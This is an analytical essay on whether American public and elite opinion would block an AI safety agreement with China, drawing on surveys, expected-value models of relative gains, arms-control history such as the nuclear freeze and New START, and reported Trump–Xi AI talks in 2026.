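The best-known comparison between AI researchers and the public is several years old. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading conferences. In September and October 2019, the researchers rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage various problems carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

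The researchers gave "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" an average of 1.77, the lowest of 13 issues. Most of the others scored about 2.5. The American public had given the same issue 2.52 in a 2018 survey.

This does not mean that researchers cared less about beating China. The question was about the dangers of competition, so researchers could have rated it low because they wanted the United States to win whatever the consequences, or because they thought the rivalry was exaggerated. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the wording may have lowered the score, because researchers who thought the risks were real may have doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help.

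Nationality may explain part of the gap. Researchers with first degrees from Europe rated the issue 1.59, compared with 1.90 for those with first degrees from the United States and 2.26 for those with first degrees from China. The difference between the US and China groups could be due to chance. Each researcher saw only five of the 13 issues, so about 200 people rated this one, with far fewer in each national group.

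The answers about trust are more relevant to an agreement. On another scale from 0 to 3, researchers rated their trust in the United Nations to shape AI in the public interest at 1.74, while the American public rated theirs at 1.06. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, about half the public's 1.56. Many researchers might therefore have supported international oversight of AI, although trusting the United Nations is different from trusting China.

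More recent evidence comes mainly from what prominent people in AI have said. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts such statements by what the speakers expect to happen. Some expect the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Others expect humanity to lose control of such AI. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power.

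People with the same r can favor opposite policies if these expectations differ. Suppose an American thinks that whichever country develops advanced AI first will gain 100 and the other nothing, and that the United States has a 60% chance of being first if both countries race and a 50% chance if both slow down. Racing is then better for the United States for any r from 0 to 1.

Now suppose this person also thinks AI might escape human control and leave both countries with nothing. The chance is 30% if the countries race and 2% if they both slow down. With r = 0, racing is worth 70% of 60, or 42, and slowing down is worth 98% of 50, or 49. The person now prefers the mutual slowdown as long as r is below a third.

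Company leaders have called for both racing and restraint. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, arguing that democracies need better AI models than China's to prevail. They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Ortutay and Sanders reported more recent calls for a slowdown. These may mean that company leaders have become more worried about AI, but people can also want both a lead and a slowdown.

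### What officials do when holding back a rival has a cost

Government decisions can be better evidence of preferences than statements because they often involve giving something up. In a 1991 study of American policy towards Japan, Mastanduno looked at aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Officials worried about Japan's relative gains, but this did not always determine policy. The administration of George H. W. Bush reopened an agreement to develop a fighter jet with Japan, partly to limit the technology Japan would receive. But it declined to give large subsidies to American makers of high-definition television, where Japanese firms were ahead.

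In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, and that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. The next month the administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, even though American chipmakers would lose business.

Support for the chip restrictions comes closer to a real sacrifice than anything in the trade experiments. If the restrictions cost the United States 2 units and China 10, an official with an r above 0.2 would support them. But an official who cared only about American welfare might support them too, if they expected China to use the chips for weapons. The cost also fell mainly on a few companies, so officials themselves gave up little.

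The same administration made an agreement with China where both countries stood to lose. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. So officials who wanted a large lead in AI could still accept a common rule. This rule was easy to accept, though, because neither government had much reason to give AI that control, and the agreement included no inspections.

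Congress has also rejected a policy that supporters presented as necessary to beat China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race. The House of Representatives passed a bill containing the proposal in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. This suggests that talk of a race doesn't reliably predict how legislators will vote. It doesn't show that senators were indifferent to China's progress, since many had other reasons for their vote, such as protecting their states' own laws.

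### Why public statements can mislead

Experts may sound tougher on China in public than they are in private. To test this, Cerny and Truex randomly assigned about half of their respondents to enter their names before answering. The other half were told their answers were anonymous. If experts felt they had to sound tough, the named respondents should have sounded more hostile to China.

Across the whole sample, giving a name made little difference. But 108 respondents said they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China. In this group, those who gave their names were more likely to call China an enemy and to support containing it. The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

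The result for these 108 people is suggestive but uncertain. Cerny and Truex asked about pressure at the end of the survey, so having to enter a name could have affected who reported pressure. People with favourable views of China were also especially likely to drop out when asked for their names, which could make the remaining named respondents look more hostile to China. But Cerny and Truex calculate that the dropouts should have made the effect look smaller.

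Cerny and Truex's interviews with 55 professionals help explain how the pressure works. Some interviewees said that Washington treats "dovish" views as naive. It was more common for people to present their proposals in the language of threat, to make them more persuasive, than to hide their opinions. Cerny and Truex call this "discourse mirroring". For example, someone who wanted an AI safety agreement might present it as a way to stop China from catching up. One interviewee called the result "hawkflation", because people seem more hostile to China than they are.

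The Wire China's *America’s foreign policy hands talk tough on China* (2025), which reports on the same research, says experts learn to avoid words such as "cooperation", especially around members of Congress. Experts who hear their colleagues talk tough may then conclude that they all mean it. *Under Pressure*, a summary by Cerny and Truex in China Focus, suggests that this leads people to overestimate support for confrontation. The survey gives this some support, since about 34% of the least confrontational quarter of respondents reported pressure, compared with 16% of the most confrontational quarter.

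Politicians and companies have further reasons to talk about a race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri argues that such talk persists because it gives politicians a simple story and helps companies avoid oversight. A company can benefit from weaker rules whether or not its leaders care about China, so its statements are weak evidence about r, although its leaders may sincerely believe them.

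Politicians may also misjudge what voters want to hear. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Jordan Tama, American University, 2026) describes surveys of nearly 5,000 foreign-policy experts and more than 13,000 other Americans between 2004 and 2024. The experts often underestimated the public's interest in engaging with the world. This is different from overestimating the public's hostility to China, but it could make an international agreement look riskier to politicians than it is.

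Official statements can understate rivalry too. In April 2023 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that American security measures were not meant to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. That is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead. Yellen was trying to improve relations with China, so she would have had good reason not to mention any wish to hold it back.

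### Do elites care more about relative gains than voters do?

The Chicago Council's 2020 surveys seem to suggest that opinion leaders prefer to hold China back. *Divisions on US-China Policy* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) compares 927 opinion leaders with 2,111 members of the public. Both groups answered the Council's usual question about whether to cooperate with China or limit its power. In each party, a larger share of leaders than of the public chose limiting its power.

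| Share who preferred to limit China's power, 2020 | Opinion leaders | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 88% | 64% |
| Independents | 53% | 49% |
| Democrats | 44% | 36% |

The gap among Republicans is far too large to be chance, but the gap among independents could easily be. Whether elites as a whole are tougher than voters depends on their mix of parties. In a group with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, these figures imply that 66% of leaders and 50% of the public would choose limiting. With three Democrats for every Republican, as a group of academics might have, 55% of leaders would.

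The difference may also depend on the choice offered. In 2024 the Council let people choose a mixture of cooperation and limits. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Republican Foreign Policy Experts Signal Strong Support for Taiwan* that most leaders and most of the public in every party chose the mixture. Only 30% of Republican leaders wanted to focus strictly on limiting China, the same share as among the Republican public, and none wanted to focus strictly on cooperation.

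According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 67% of the Republican public in 2024 chose limiting China when cooperation was the only alternative, more than twice the share that chose it when a mixture of both was also an option. Many of the Republican leaders who chose limiting in 2020 might therefore have chosen a mixture if offered one. The public has moved towards cooperation since 2024, but these surveys can't show whether leaders have too.

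On trade, the leaders of the two parties were further apart than their voters. In the 2024 surveys, 76% of Republican leaders and 69% of the Republican public said that trade with China weakened American security more than it strengthened it. Among Democrats, 65% of leaders and 49% of the public said that trade strengthened security. Elites may also expect larger economic benefits from trade, which would give them more to lose from a policy that holds China back. The South China Morning Post reports that in a survey for the East-West Center, a research organisation in Hawaii, political and business elites were much more likely than other Americans to think that China and other Asian countries benefited their state's economy.

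The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies that had run the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary people. According to Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, these studies contained 162 comparisons of how strongly the two groups reacted to a text or other experimental change. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Kertzer found a clear difference in only 19 of them, or about 12%.

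Kertzer also found that elites and the public had more similar opinions on foreign policy once he adjusted for traits such as age, sex and education. Before the adjustment, the correlation between the two groups' answers was as low as 0.38 in one year and never above 0.80; afterward, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. The blog Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that many of the gaps come from elites' demographic makeup, not from their expertise. Pew Research Center found that older people and men cared most about American leadership in AI, and Congress is older and more male than the country. Its members might therefore care more about leading in AI than the average voter, even if holding office had no effect on their views.

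Guntermann and Lenz urge caution about the experiments, because elites and the public can appear to react alike when a text affects neither. They excluded 23 comparisons, such as those that tested a placebo. In the other 139, the text or change clearly affected the public in only 28, and elites reacted differently in 12 of those. It clearly affected elites in only 30, and the public reacted differently in 19 of those. Some of these differences may be exaggerated, because selecting the strongest reactions in one group also selects some that were strong by chance. But the results suggest that Kertzer's 12% is too low for texts that people react to, such as Yeung and Quek's sentence about China's larger gain.

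Researchers could test whether elites react to that sentence as the public did by showing each congressional staffer one of Yeung and Quek's two descriptions of the win-win deal with China, chosen at random. If the staff reacted as strongly as the public, and their answers varied as much, a survey of about 300 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in support. The Chicago Council's 2024 leader survey reached more people than that, but recruiting 300 congressional staff would be much harder than recruiting 300 academics.

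## Does public opinion stand in the way of a safety agreement with China

No president has to hold a referendum on an AI agreement with China. The president would negotiate it, and if it took the form of a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. Voters can stop an agreement only by making politicians afraid to support one. A pessimist would expect them to, for four reasons:

1. Voters weigh relative gains, so they mind when China gains more than the United States.
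2. A safety agreement would cost the United States part of its lead in AI.
3. Voters would notice this and punish the leaders who agreed to it.
4. Leaders avoid doing things that voters punish.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true to a sufficient degree. For example, voters who mind China's gains only slightly may still favor an agreement that makes them much safer.

### How much rivalry it takes to reject an agreement

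Americans seem to count China's gains against a deal. In the 2018 trade-war experiment, they liked a deal less when China would gain more from it, though on average they still leaned towards it. But nobody has measured how much weight people give to China's gains (r), and the r at which a person would reject an AI agreement depends on how dangerous they think AI is.

Suppose a race between the two countries carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 100. If there is no disaster, the United States gains 20 and China gains 10. An agreement cuts the chance of disaster to 2%, and if there is no disaster, each country gains 15.

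| | Racing | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both lose 100 | 10% | 2% |
| Gains otherwise (United States, China) | 20, 10 | 15, 15 |
| Expected American result | 8 | 12.7 |
| Expected Chinese result | −1 | 12.7 |

An American with weight r values racing at 8 + r, because China's expected loss of 1 counts in favour of racing, and values the agreement at 12.7 − 12.7r. They prefer the agreement only if r is below about 0.34.

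If the American instead thinks that racing carries a 30% chance of disaster, and that the agreement would still cut it to 2%, racing has an expected result of −16 for the United States and −23 for China. Racing is then worth −16 + 23r to this person, and the threshold rises to about 0.80, even though the person's feelings towards China have not changed.

| Believed chance of disaster if both countries race | Prefers the agreement if r is below |
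|---|---|
| 5% | No value (rejects it even at r = 0) |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.91 |

How likely people think the shared loss is therefore matters as much as rivalry. Someone who puts the danger at 5% rejects the agreement even if they don't mind China's gains at all, because the United States gives up too much for the added safety. Someone with an r of 0.5 rejects the agreement if they put the danger at 10% and accepts it if they put the danger at 20%.

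Most of Politico's respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but some may have meant a 1% chance and others 50%. Distrust of China also matters, because if people think Chinese cheating would leave the risk at 8%, the agreement's expected value to the United States falls to 5.8 and even a person with r = 0 would rather race.

For a person with r = 1, the American loss of 100 and the Chinese loss of 100 cancel out. That person values the agreement at zero and would race for a 1% chance of finishing ahead, even if the chance of disaster were 99%, so no warning about AI could change their mind.

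Probably few people think this way about a disaster that could kill them. If an American ignores China's losses in a disaster, as Rousseau's findings suggest some people would, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.34 to about 0.82. Keeping r constant in the formula may therefore make voters look more hostile to a safety agreement than they would be.

### Whether an agreement has to cost the lead

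In the example, the agreement eliminates an American lead of 10 units. Suppose instead that it cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 2% and leaves the gains if there is no disaster at 20 for the United States and 10 for China. The agreement is then worth 17.6 − 7.8r, which is more than the 8 + r from having no agreement for every r from 0 to 1. Even a person who cares only about the gap prefers the agreement, because the United States can enjoy its lead only if there is no disaster.

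*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks of joint safety research: it could make AI more powerful in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it more useful as well as safer, and testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may involve classified knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues think verification methods and shared protocols may be better suited to cooperation.

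The Cold War offers precedents. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Americans benefited from a lower risk of a Soviet accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

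But cooperation that doesn't affect the lead in AI may also leave most of the danger in place. Shared protocols don't limit how fast either country develops AI. A limit on training would reduce the danger more, but it might well set the leading country back more than the other, and Americans disagree about which country is ahead.

Negotiators can also change the terms. In the original example, the agreement improves America's expected result by 4.7 and China's by 13.7, so the United States could ask for more. If the agreement gave the United States 18 and China 12, an American with an r below about 0.71 would accept it, and China would still do better than it would by racing, even if it cared only about the gap. But many Chinese citizens expect the United States to treat China as an equal and may see those terms as an insult.

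### Whether voters would notice

Voters can't punish leaders for an agreement they haven't heard of. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) cites a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. A majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% nothing at all, so few could have said which country got the better deal.

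An AI agreement might attract more attention. People use AI every day, and companies that stood to lose money from the agreement would have reason to publicise its faults. An agreement that nobody noticed at first could become a scandal years later if inspectors caught China cheating.

Even voters who notice an agreement may care more about other issues. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) reports that 48% called the cost of living the most important factor in how they would vote in the November 2026 midterm elections. In a New York Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted the Republicans more on AI and 40% the Democrats (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). With a gap that small, neither party has much reason to think that AI will win or lose it an election, although the Republicans trailed by 32 points among voters under 30.

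Other research gives leaders more reason to worry. Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) cites studies which found that voters punish leaders who seem to cooperate too much with a rival, and that dovish presidents may wait until they are comfortably ahead in the polls before seeking better relations. Trager's *A Preference for War*, which describes an experiment on fairness and leaders' approval with a national sample of American adults, concludes that leaders have less incentive to accept a settlement that looks as if the other side imposed it. A president could therefore lose approval over terms that would have been popular if they had seemed like an American idea. Likewise, a president who boasts of forcing China to give way makes it harder for China's leaders to sign.

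### Why hawks can sell what doves can't

Most voters and most senators know less than the president about whether a rival will keep its word, so they look at who is recommending the deal. Political scientists call the resulting advantage for hawkish leaders "Nixon to China", after the anti-communist president who visited Beijing in 1972. Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* and found that hawkish leaders were better placed at home than doves to start reconciling with an enemy.

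Kreps and colleagues explain the advantage with a model of arms control. A politician values the resources left for civilian use, plus g times the country's share of some contested good, such as influence, where a higher g means a more hawkish politician. The country's share of the good equals its share of the two rivals' total military effort. Suppose both countries spend 40% of their resources on their armed forces and a treaty would cut this to 20%. The outcomes are worth the following to a dove with g = 1 and a hawk with g = 2.

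| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| Hawk | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.47 |

Both politicians gain if both countries cut, because the balance of power stays the same and each country saves money. If the rival cheats, the hawk is worse off than without a treaty, but the dove is still slightly better off. A hawk would sign only if the rival was likely to comply, but a dove would sign even while expecting it to cheat, so a sceptical senator can't tell from a dove's signature whether the rival is likely to comply.

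The same reasoning should apply to AI. A president who had always opposed slowing down American companies would be more convincing when vouching for China's good faith than one who wanted them to slow down whatever China did.

In the model, dovish presidents can still get a treaty approved, but they have to concede more to win over a hawkish expert in Congress, usually by spending more on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. Barack Obama obtained New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over SALT II, an earlier treaty with the Soviet Union, before a series of crises made the necessary concessions too large. For an AI treaty, the concession might be more funding for military AI, which could undo some of the safety the treaty was meant to provide.

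The Senate's record, which Kreps and colleagues compiled, fits this account.

| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Democrat | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), 1987 | Republican | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Democrat | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
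| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Republican | 94–0 | 100% | 100% |
| New START | Democrat | 71–26 | 90% | 32% |

Democratic senators voted for these treaties regardless of which party's president had signed them. Republican senators supported those signed by Republican presidents but, in recent decades, mostly opposed those signed by Democratic ones. The treaties differed in content, so the president's party doesn't fully explain the votes. But 34 senators can block a treaty, so opposition from most of one party can be enough to defeat it, even if most of the public supports it. A president can avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement instead, though a later president can withdraw from it more easily than from a treaty.

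Voters also take cues from party leaders. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) reports two large experiments on representative samples that tested how partisanship and party cues affect reactions to a president's handling of a crisis. Goldfien counts the results among the evidence that cooperative policies win more support when a hawkish leader pursues them. If that holds for AI, Donald Trump is better placed than any Democrat to persuade the voters most opposed to a deal, since most of his movement's supporters want to limit China's power.

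Trump is an imperfect example of a hawk, however, because he has imposed tariffs on China but has also sought deals with its president, Xi Jinping. A hawk's endorsement also helps only if people trust his judgement on the subject, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of American adults disapprove of the way Trump has handled AI.

An agreement also needs a willing partner. Goldfien argues that hawks have the advantage in democracies, where leaders must convince voters, while doves have it in autocracies, where leaders can largely ignore public opinion. Ronald Reagan's reputation as a hawk helped him persuade Americans to accept arms control, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to offer it and was free to do so. Goldfien finds the same pairing in the peace between Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Both cases ended in agreement, so they can't show how often a hawk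 and a dove fail to reach one. But they suggest that Xi's attitude to cooperation could matter at least as much as American public opinion.

### The nuclear freeze as a precedent

The closest precedent for a mutual limit on AI is the early-1980s campaign to freeze American and Soviet nuclear weapons at their existing levels. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reports a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72% of Americans supported a freeze, but only 30% would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength. At least 42% therefore supported a freeze only if it gave the Soviets no advantage.

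The drop shows concern about relative gains, though people may have been driven more by fear of Soviet weapons than by a wish to be ahead. The 72% matters just as much, because it shows that most Americans would accept a mutual limit with an enemy as long as they did not expect to fall behind.

That support did not turn the freeze into law. In the summer of 1982 the freeze fell two votes short in the House of Representatives, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*. The House later passed a freeze resolution, but it failed in the Republican-controlled Senate. Voters in eight states backed the freeze in November 1982, yet a poll for TIME found that 39% of Americans accepted Reagan's claim that foreign communists had duped the movement's leaders. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate who lost to Reagan in 1984, cited the millions who had voted for the freeze as a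 sign of public concern about nuclear war in *Arms Control and the 1984 Election*.

The campaign may still have influenced Reagan. In the spring of 1982 the White House set up a special group to counter the movement's effect on public opinion, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. *Nuclear Arms Control*, a New Leader article from the time, predicted that public pressure could push the administration into talks sooner than it wanted. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) says the movement is credited with creating the conditions for Reagan's change of course. But that is an opinion piece from a sympathetic outlet, and the campaign's effect is hard to separate from that of Gorbachev's arrival in 1985.

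Opinion also followed events, so a poll taken in 1982 could not have predicted how Americans would receive the INF Treaty in 1987. Goldfien notes that approval of Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, whereas approval of Reagan's rose sharply when he began to engage with Moscow. One reason may be that Reagan had rearmed first. The Chicago Council's 1982 survey found that his military spending had probably helped Americans feel more secure. Gorbachev may also have helped. When he came to Washington to sign the treaty, twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably.

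Public support for a limit on AI could be harder or easier to win than support for a limit on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a company is training inside a data centre, so a promise of equal limits may be less believable. Many Americans also hope that AI will bring better medicine or cheaper services, whereas few expected to benefit personally from another warhead. But those benefits don't depend on being ahead of China, so falling slightly behind might worry people less than a Soviet advantage in missiles did.

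Freeze campaigners also spent years building support. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes a plan for 1980 to 1984 that began with peace groups, moved on to major interest groups and public education, and only then brought the issue into elections. Polls about AI mostly record what people say before anyone has made a comparable effort to persuade them.

### What happened in the autumn of 2026

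In September 2026, several heads of AI companies asked for regulation. Trump called their warnings a "hoax", and he has argued that slowing down would help China. Yet later that month he held a summit with Xi at which the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In early November, Reuters reported that Trump did not mind guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

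Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The president had said that beating China was what mattered most in AI, yet he announced talks with China less than two months before the midterms, despite any fear that voters would punish him for it. But the talks are a weak test of the pessimistic argument, because nothing in them is known to slow American AI, so voters had little to object to. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, likewise reports that neither side had explained how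 the Shenzhen understanding would work.

Trump's condition for guardrails resembles the one most Americans attached to the nuclear freeze. He may have been responding to public opinion or may just share it. His record on other issues suggests he doesn't follow polls closely. Zapler reports that he went to war with Iran when 48% of Americans opposed it and 35% supported it, and that he kept defending tariffs although only a third approved of his handling of them. The Constitution also bars him from running again, though his party's candidates still need votes.

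### Obstacle, permission or minor factor

Public opinion seems most likely to stand in the way of an agreement that would visibly lose the United States its lead. Support for the nuclear freeze fell from 72% to 30% when people considered a Soviet advantage, and Americans were split in 2026 on whether to risk falling behind to make AI safer. Opponents could block a treaty with 34 senators, many from states where voters care more than average about beating China, even if most of the country supported it. Public opinion would be a much smaller obstacle to an agreement that kept the two countries' positions roughly as they were.

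Others could read the same polls as evidence that the public would accept an agreement. More than half of Americans favour cooperation with China, and large majorities want AI to be safer even if it develops more slowly. A president who wanted an agreement could appeal to those views, particularly a president with a hawkish reputation. On this reading, polls still can't predict whether a leader will seek an agreement. The public supported arms control throughout Reagan's presidency. He refused the freeze it wanted and later signed a treaty that removed a whole class of missiles, but only after he and the Soviet leadership both wanted one.

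Public opinion may also matter little. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about New START, and the cost of living decides more votes than AI does. Trump and Xi may settle the matter before voters form a view, based on what they want and what their advisers think inspectors could verify. This explanation fits the events of 2026 best, but so far those events have involved only commitments that required little sacrifice. A two-year halt to training new models would affect jobs, share prices and products that more than half the country may use, and voters would be much more likely to notice. Senators who overestimate the public's hostility to China could also reject an agreement that most of their voters would have accepted.
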